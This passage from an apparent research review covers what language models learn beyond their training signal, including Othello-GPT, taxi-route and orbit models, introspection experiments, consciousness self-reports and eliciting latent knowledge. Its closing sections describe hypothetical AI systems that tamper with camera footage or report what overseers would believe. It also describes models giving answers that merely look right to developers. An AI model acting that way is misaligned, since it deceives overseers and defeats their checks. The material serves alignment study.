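Researchers can most easily check for unscored knowledge in a small artificial world, where they choose what to score and know the truth about everything else. For example, they can score a model only on the moves of a board game, then test what it has learned about the board.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of past moves does not directly show who holds each square.

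Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT to predict the next square in such lists. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4. It was scored only on these predictions, never on whether it had the colours of the discs right.

After the model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This copy's error rate on games it had not seen was 0.02 per cent.

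### Why an intervention shows more than a probe

The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. As Othello-GPT processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers, called *activations*. The researchers trained probes to estimate from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white.

The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer of computation got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the model's best layer. But the activations also contain information about the moves, so a powerful probe might learn to compute the board from those. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random parameters, and these got about a quarter of the squares wrong. The trained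 network's lower error rate must come from something that Othello-GPT learned in training.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, but researchers can test this with an *intervention*. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and then let the model finish its computation. If the model relies on this representation of the board, it should predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

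The predictions changed in this way. Across 1,000 positions, they contained an average of 0.12 errors each, compared with 2.68 without the intervention, counting both illegal moves the model included and legal moves it missed. On 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Memory of similar games cannot explain this, because the training data contained no games that led to those boards.

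Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes for colours. They could then change a disc's owner in the model's representation just by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position. This representation suits the scored task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are labelled this way.

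Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the model often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler methods work late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in late positions, so it appears to use both the board and these shortcuts.

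Later work has mostly supported the main finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test that needs no labelled examples. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to find legal moves. A rival account from 2024 describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", meaning a large collection of local rules. This seriously challenges the idea that the model follows a single procedure, but such rules could still produce an accurate representation of the board.

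### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that contains no information about the board, and always gives each column a probability of one seventh, will still suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

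In their main experiment, the researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and turned each ride into a list of directions, such as "north" and "east", on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each model received the start, the destination and the directions so far, and was scored only on predicting the next direction. One model trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes.

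The models did very well by ordinary standards. At least 96 per cent of the routes they gave for new trips were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Linear probes could usually identify the current intersection from the models' activations.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated the city consistently. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, a model with a correct map would allow the same further directions for both. If the taxis are at different intersections or have different destinations, some sequence of directions must be possible for one but not the other, and the model should allow it only for that one. A model with a correct map scores 1 on both tests. In a separate test, the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with the legal turn to which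 the model gave the lowest probability, and checked whether the whole route was still valid.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Consistency in the same situation | Telling situations apart | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
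| Random | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The researchers also drew the map implied by the directions from the model trained on random routes. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and many that would need flyovers to cross other streets. To test whether a few random errors could explain this, they added errors at random to directions from the true map, at the same rate as the model's. The map they drew from those directions looked much more like Manhattan.

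Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that always predicts exactly which next turns are legal must have the whole map right. The Connect 4 example shows that almost perfect prediction gives no such guarantee. The world-model theorems of Richens and colleagues apply to imperfect agents, but only to those that can reach a wide range of goals, so they don't cover a model that breaks down after a few detours.

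Training on random routes helped a great deal, probably because a taxi on a shortest route rarely ends up anywhere unexpected. Random routes cover many more combinations of position and destination, so training rewards knowing where an unusual turn leads. Some of the improvement may have come from the amount of data, since there were 91 million random routes and only 2.9 million shortest ones. But the model trained on 31 million routes with imitated traffic did no better overall than the one trained on shortest routes, which suggests that variety mattered more than quantity.

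The same tests gave a similar result for Othello. The model trained on random games did well on them and kept playing almost perfectly when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. A model that Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games did badly on the tests and failed immediately after forced moves. But it was trained on far fewer games, about 110,000 instead of 20 million, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

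General language models of the time showed the same gap. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but scored only 0.21 for consistency when different clues left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the sun, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

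Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of positions. Each sequence came from a solar system with up to ten planets. They scored the model on predicting the next position and never on forces or masses. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers tested for gravity by training the model further on a small sample of true forces and examining how it predicted the rest, rather than by using an ordinary probe. These predictions reveal the model's inductive bias. A model that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should need only a few examples.

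In one test, the model learned the forces at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One of them was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. As a control, they gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same program then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

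This test seems fair even though the model could not have learned a planet's own mass from the orbits, since that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test orbit in the further training, and within one orbit only the distance changes. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses do affect the motion, and the model still didn't learn the law.

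A smaller experiment tested three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing values. The prompt did not say that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, although these models had almost certainly read Newton's law many times. The models probably failed to recognise that the law applied. The experiment also used only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about what they knew.

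### A rival explanation of the orbit result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token, so the model had to learn which intervals were close together in space. Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that it had only partly learned this. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the model's representation of its token had an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud of points. A model that represents distances this badly cannot calculate a force that depends on them.

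Liu and colleagues first replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this and found that it worked less well. Small errors build up as the model predicts one position from another, and Liu and colleagues reduced this buildup by adding random noise to the positions during training. With that change, numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data tested.

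They then varied how many past positions the model could use. They report that a model with a long history fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done, while a model that can use only the most recent positions develops internal representations of Newton's forces. This makes sense because an ellipse is hard to fit to so few positions, but the force helps predict the next one. Over a short enough interval, Newton's laws determine the next position from just the current and previous ones.

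If this is right, the 2025 result shows what one design learned and does not reveal a general limit on prediction training. But Liu and colleagues chose their restriction because they knew that Newton's law depends only on the immediate past. Although they point out that their assumptions are much weaker than building in the law itself, a scientist looking for an unknown law might not know which restriction to impose. Their experiments also used simpler data, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass.

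### Facts scattered across training examples

The Othello, taxi and orbit models started with no knowledge, but a large language model already contains a great deal of information that might help it interpret new data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a model can state a fact that its new training examples together imply but that no single example contains.

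In one task, researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on the distances and directions between known cities and five places, Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, which were identified only by labels such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden place, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km so that the model could not simply match distances it remembered. Training scored only the distances and directions. When later asked which city a label stood for, the model named the right one 56 per cent of the time. It also gave the right local dish an average probability of 57 per cent in five-option questions whose wrong answers came from nearby countries.

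A model might say "Paris" because Paris is famous. Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the trained model gave each city's name in response to any of the labels, and they gave the multiple-choice questions to a model without the extra training. The trained model clearly beat both baselines. The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples into a prompt for ordinary GPT-3.5, which did no better than baseline. This suggests that the trained model had learned the cities' identities during training, because if it had only recalled examples and worked out the answer when asked, GPT-3.5 with the examples in its prompt should have done at least as well.

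Other tasks had more mixed results. In one, the models learned to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions, each with a meaningless name, and then had to write out the definitions. They gave the right definition of *x* − 1 about 65 per cent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define *x* + 5, often writing *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because they did well on unusual functions such as *x* + 883. The researchers list several possible causes, including chance, but do not claim to know which is right.

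In another task, the models predicted single flips of a coin that landed on one side either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Distinguishing these two cases with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked which figure was right, every model preferred 80 per cent. Models trained on the 80 per cent coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of the preference to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly. The models had therefore picked up the difference, even though many gave the wrong answer. They also exaggerated the bias, predicting the likelier side of the 80 per cent coin more than 90 per cent of the time.

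A model's existing beliefs can also lead it to the wrong answer. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. For this reason, Treutlein and colleagues chose large, famous cities for the main experiment, so the 56 per cent figure would probably be lower for less famous ones.

The researchers found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and they reproduced one result with Llama 3. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups the finding with later evidence that models can describe behaviour they have been trained to show. But the original researchers made their datasets for these tasks, with thousands of examples pointing to each hidden fact. In ordinary training text, the evidence for any one fact is much less concentrated, and they thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could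 make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

### Does usefulness predict what a model learns?

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn only as much as the scored task requires. Two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and a model scored on legal moves gains less from distinguishing them. They trained several networks on Othello games and then trained them further to predict the whole board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board exactly.

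They also randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board, trained the networks on 100 examples and checked whether the networks treated different boards differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. All five types of network scored higher on the pairs with different legal moves.

This seems to conflict with the probes that read 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Part of the explanation is that small error rates per square add up over a board's 64 squares. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with that accuracy would get the entire board right only about 77 per cent of the time. The two methods also measure different things, since a probe finds information present in the activations, while further training shows which information the model relies on when it learns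 something new.

The networks had still learned more than a list of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues trained them to predict which player had more discs on the board, which had never affected their original score. The transformer already trained on Othello reached 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one trained from scratch. Finding a legal move can require knowing who owns each disc, though not how many each player has, and a model that tracks ownership has most of what it needs to compare the totals.

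How useful something is for the scored task therefore predicts fairly well whether these models learn it. Othello-GPT represents who owns each disc, because that determines which moves are legal. The taxi models learned much more about the city when their training routes took unexpected turns. Inferring a single fact, such as that City 50337 is Paris, lets a language model use the geography it has already learned to predict hundreds of distances. A model that can predict orbits by fitting ellipses gains little from representing forces.

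The relationship is loose, however. Liu and colleagues changed what a model learned by changing the form of its data, without changing its task of predicting orbits. A fact can also be useful to a model that cannot state it. In one task in *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs of an unlabelled mixture of two functions almost perfectly, but did poorly when asked to pick the two functions from a list of five.

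Training did not score any of the facts that the models recovered, but each fact affected the moves, distances or outputs that training did score. The mass of a small planet in the orbit study comes closest to a fact without such effects. The force on the planet depends on its mass, but a model could predict the planet's path almost perfectly without information about the mass.

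## Can a model hold accurate beliefs about itself that it was never trained to report?

Boards, cities and orbits are all outside the model, but a language model can also answer questions about itself. These questions are a useful test of what it knows beyond its training signal, because training never scored some of the answers. Most of its training text describes other authors, so a model that only repeated this text would describe their thoughts and habits instead of its own. Researchers can also check many of its answers by running the model to see what it does, or by reading or changing its activations.

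Developers train chat models on how to talk about themselves, so a model that says "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" may be right only because its developer taught it that sentence. Researchers therefore ask about things the developers had no answer to, or change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes. They are looking for *privileged access*, which is knowledge of one's own states that an outsider with the same evidence would lack.

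### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if told to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". They then gave it that sentence separately. If it wrote "Fuji", the right prediction was "u". The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

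Models were bad at predicting their own behaviour at first. GPT-4o was right 32.6 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than if it had always given the most common answer. After further training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy rose to 49.4 per cent on sets of prompts left out of that training. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the same kind of records about GPT-4o, predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with only 36.6 per cent accuracy. Llama also predicted its own behaviour more accurately (48.5 per cent) than GPT-4o predicted Llama's (31.8 per cent), although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. Training GPT-4o on more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour made no meaningful difference.

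The predictions also contained information that the extra training had left out. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. It should predict "a" as its second character 70 per cent of the time. The training examples gave only the most likely answer, but Llama's predicted probabilities still moved much closer to its real ones, with the average error falling from 23.0 to 8.7 points. The error was 21.3 points for a model trained on another model's behaviour.

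In these tests, training had rewarded self-prediction in general, so the new prompts were new cases of a rewarded skill. In a further experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it responded to other prompts. It was never trained to predict this new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

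Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would write, then finds the second character. This would explain why the predictions changed along with the behaviour, since the same computation produces both, and why models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, which is too long to work out in one step. On some short tasks, too, models were no better at predicting themselves than another model was. Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers, while GPT-4o was 76.5 per cent accurate at predicting this about Llama.

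### Describing a habit

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code. The examples never described the habit, and the models were not trained to describe themselves, but they could say what the habit was when asked. This resembles how GPT-3.5 worked out from scattered distances which city a label stood for, except that here the hidden fact is about the model itself.

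Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers correctly described the model's habit 100 per cent of the time for risky choices and 85 per cent for insecure code. In a third task, the model had learned to get the user to say a certain word that the model had to avoid. Its answers revealed the word 66 per cent of the time when it was "ring" and 56 per cent when it was "spring".

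These models needed very little change to acquire both the habit and the description of it. Bozoukov and colleagues adjusted a small set of parameters in a single layer, then got nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed set of numbers to an unadjusted model's activations. The set for risky choices had almost nothing in common with the set for insecure code, and adding the set for one habit produced descriptions of the other only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models may be adopting separate "personas" instead of developing a general awareness of themselves.

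A fixed change like this suggests a fairly simple explanation. If training strengthens whatever represents a liking for risk, this could affect both how the model gambles and the word it chooses to describe itself. The description would then be accurate and have the same cause as the habit, without the model examining its own choices. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) suggest in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that the original training text may already have linked insecure code with people's statements that they write dangerous code.

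### Failing to report linguistic knowledge

Song and colleagues looked for privileged access in an area where language models are very capable. A model gives every sentence a probability, so researchers can measure directly which of two sentences it gives the higher probability. They can also ask the model which sentence is better English. If the model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

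The researchers tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, and on choices between two possible next words. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Models generally answered the grammar questions well, but the strength of their stated preferences correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, at 0.25 or less. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than one would expect from how similar the models were.

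Song and colleagues think Binder's results may partly reflect similarity. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict itself better just because it resembles itself more than it resembles the other. This concern is reasonable, but it is less damaging if a model predicts itself by working out what it would do, because that method depends on the resemblance. The comparison between very similar models is also limited, because their probabilities were so alike that a model with privileged access would have had little chance to show it.

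The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues also found little ability before the extra training, which Song and colleagues did not give their models. Both results fit the view that models can learn to report some facts about themselves but do not automatically have access to everything that guides their output.

### Noticing an inserted concept

A more direct test is to add a pattern to the model's activations and ask whether it detects anything. Lindsey (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern for a concept such as "bread", he recorded the activations when he asked the model about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into it, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected anything and,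 if so, what. The prompt contains no sign of the injection, and ordinary training contains no injections, so training probably never scored such reports.

Lindsey set four requirements for introspection:

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true.
- **Grounding.** It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality.** The model must not learn of the state by reading its own output.
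- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must represent the fact that it is in the state before saying so. A model that has an urge to say "love" and ends the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word does not meet this requirement.

He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the tests, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. The released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Adding the patterns did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

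Failures were much more common. With the pattern for "ocean", a model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even successful answers often included claims Lindsey could not check, such as that the thought felt unusually intense. He accepts that he did not directly demonstrate the fourth requirement.

Another experiment tested whether a model uses information about its earlier states without being asked to introspect. Lindsey placed an irrelevant word, such as "bread", in the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he also added the activation pattern for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the model's internal states. Using those states also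 led the model to a false belief, because it had not chosen the word in either case.

### What do the models detect?

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated the main experiment, and most got similar reports from open models. They disagree about what the reports mean.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but they named the right concept no more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8 per cent of cases, whatever the researchers had injected. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple".

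The timing suggests that detecting an injection is separate from naming the concept. Wrong names appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones could take about 43. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the model still detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers. Lederman and Mahowald think the model detects something unusual, then guesses what it is. Continued injection pushes the model towards the right word, as it would in any other conversation.

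Their controls also show how fragile the detection is. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one layer without this problem, it still claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so some sensitivity seems to remain. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that adding a document about introspection to the prompt raised Qwen-32B's accuracy but lowered Llama-70B's from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

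Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injections at all. In Lindsey's design, a model's state is unusual only when a researcher has changed its activations, so a model will answer correctly even if it detects only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. When the researchers added a third answer option for manipulation through the prompt, both models still failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

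This is strong evidence that these two models cannot recognise an injection as such, but they may still have some information about their own states. Singh and colleagues note that a real self-monitor might detect its own state without identifying the cause. They could not test Claude in the same way because outsiders have no access to its activations. However, Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a concept he had injected at the same point, which suggests they did not simply mistake the concept for text.

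### Reports without chat training

Lindsey also tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. They often reported injections that had not happened, and none scored above zero after he subtracted these false reports. He concluded that the later training is important for bringing out the ability.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) got a different result with an easier question in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They showed the OLMo 3 32B model nine sentences, changed its activations during one of them and asked which one. The finished base model picked the right sentence 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent by chance. Prediction training was apparently enough for the model to report this fact about its own processing, even though no training example had scored it on doing so.

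The researchers also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. The model contained the information long before it could report the altered sentence. Even before any training, the probe reached 37.2 per cent. The altered sentence leaves such an obvious trace that reporting it may take very little self-knowledge. When the researchers made the change at a later layer, the fully trained model's accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent.

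### Could an outsider work out the same answers?

Some apparently introspective answers do not require access to internal states. In one 2025 experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group of a new sentence. Singh and colleagues trained a simple program that had access only to the model's initial codes for the words, not to those activations, and it did as well as the model or better. They found the same for a test where models judged how strongly they held one belief against another. On Gemma 3 27B, the program was right about the strength of the factually correct belief 57 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the model.

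Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, apply a weaker standard. They deny that a model introspects when it describes how it wrote a poem or story, but they count it as a minimal case of introspection when a model correctly infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. If the model infers this by reading its own output, as any careful reader could, it does not meet Lindsey's internality requirement.

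People may know much about their own minds through abilities they also use for other things. Carruthers argued in 2011 that people infer their own thoughts in the same way they infer other people's. On another view, a person finds out whether they believe it will rain by considering whether it will rain. Both methods can give accurate answers without a special ability to observe one's own thoughts. A model could similarly have accurate beliefs about itself as a by-product of its ability to understand people and text. Privileged access to its own states matters most when nothing outside the model would reveal the answer.

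Some newer work claims that models do have such access. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have knowledge of their own behaviour that outside inference cannot explain, and that this ability arises from ordinary training. It also reports that performance does not carry over easily between tasks or models.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude for states it is ready to put into words, which they call the *J-space*. According to Anthropic, when "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. Training rewards such reasoning, and that training could have produced states Claude can use for many purposes, including reports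 that training never rewarded.

Most of what a model does, including using correct grammar, does not involve the J-space. This might be why the models Song and colleagues tested could not report the probabilities behind their own grammatical choices, but those were different models, and nobody has tested the connection.

### Reports about consciousness

Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model is conscious (whether there is anything it is like to be that model) independently of what it says. This makes its answer harder to check than a prediction about a second character, which they can test by running the model, or a report of an injected concept, which they can compare with the concept they injected.

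Training also shapes a model's claims about its own experiences in ways unrelated to whether they are true. Human authors describe pains, moods and memories throughout the training text, so a model that imitates them will claim to have experiences. A developer can instead train it to deny having any, or to say that the question is open.

An answer is evidence only if it is more likely when it is true than when it is false. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the model is conscious by

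P(yes | conscious) / P(yes | not conscious).

If training makes the model say yes 90 per cent of the time whether or not it is conscious, this ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the odds stay the same. The ratio for a "no" is 0.1/0.1, also 1. If consciousness did affect the answer, the ratio would be different, but nobody can measure it without already knowing which models are conscious. So neither answer is evidence by itself.

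Evidence about a model's internal workings can help show whether it is conscious only in combination with a theory of consciousness. Global workspace theory, which inspired Gurnee and colleagues, connects consciousness in people with information that is available for speech, deliberate control and flexible reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses whether the theory applies to the new findings. Someone who rejects the theory could accept every measurement of the J-space and still deny that Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

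### Perez and Long's proposal

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long, who both later worked on Binder's experiments, propose a way to make such reports more informative. They accept that current reports are unreliable, but suggest training a model on many questions about itself that have known answers, while avoiding training that pushes it towards a particular answer about consciousness. If the model learns a general way of examining itself, it might also apply it to questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers would then check how confident and stable its reports are, whether they are consistent across contexts and between similar models, and whether its internal workings support them.

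The proposal is sensible because it would at least remove some known causes of misleading answers. However, it relies on the training carrying over from questions researchers can check to one they can't. The evidence from *Looking Inward* is discouraging so far. Models that had learned to predict their own short answers improved on a similar task about predicting tokens, but not consistently on other tests of self-knowledge. These models were from 2024, and newer ones might do better.

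A model could also learn the known answers from clues in the questions, as Singh and colleagues' simple programs did. Rubin and colleagues report that Tang and others found that training on deliberate changes to a model's internal states made its reports depend less on such clues. Perez and Long's training could include such changes. But researchers can only score reports about changes they know how to make, and nobody knows how to switch a model's consciousness on or off.

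Removing biased training is also difficult. Developers could stop training a model to affirm or deny that it is conscious, but its pretraining text would still contain many descriptions of human experience. If they removed those too, the model might not understand questions about consciousness.

Consistency across models is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar training can produce the same mistake in different models. Qwen and Llama come from different companies, yet "apple" was the most common wrong guess in both. One of the Claude models Lindsey tested, a version trained to avoid refusals, also often named "apple" when he had injected nothing.

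## Will a model report its beliefs accurately where nobody can check the answer?

A model can have accurate information and still not report it. In the experiment by Rubin and colleagues, a probe could find the altered sentence long before the model could name it. Training can also create this gap. Developers usually score a model's answers, not its beliefs, so a model may learn to give the answers that look right to them. Those are the true answers when developers can check them, but on other questions the model might give a false answer that looks right even though it has the information to give the true one.

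### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and the predicted footage would still look perfect.

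To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it also answered honestly about the others. The problem of finding a training method that produces honest answers in both cases is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks.

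At least two reporters would fit the training data perfectly. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. In simple scenes the person would be right, so both reporters give the same answers. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is still there.

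Better data would help only up to a point. For example, developers could have one person operate the vault and try to fool another, then train the reporter on the operator's account of what happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would now make mistakes, but one that imitated an observer who thought of every trick a human operator might use could still answer every training question correctly. It would fail only on tampering beyond human understanding, which nobody could label reliably for the training data.

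### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues stated this problem mathematically, using causal diagrams of both the real environment and the agent's beliefs about it. They count an answer as honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, given what it has observed. This definition ignores confidence, so an agent that thinks sunshine is 51 per cent likely is honest if it answers "sunny".

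They use two football referees to show how an honest answer can fail to be truthful. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, and he repeats one of their wrong calls. The second has linesmen who are always right, but he believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. Both honestly give false answers, the first because he did not have enough information and the second because he had it but misunderstood how his linesmen behaved.

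Their first theorem covers agents with neither problem. Suppose an agent's observations always settle the answer, so that anyone with a correct model of the world would be certain of it. Then, above some level of capability, the agent's best guess is always right, and being honest is the same as being truthful. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem that an agent's model of its environment becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. Once the model gives the true answer a probability above one half, no other answer can be more probable.

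The condition about observations is strict. A weather report that makes sunshine 95 per cent likely does not meet it. But rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the condition fails, because an agent that wants to be right as often as possible should give the answer it thinks most probable. To reward true answers, though, the developers need some way of knowing which answers are true.

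### Evaluators who make predictable mistakes

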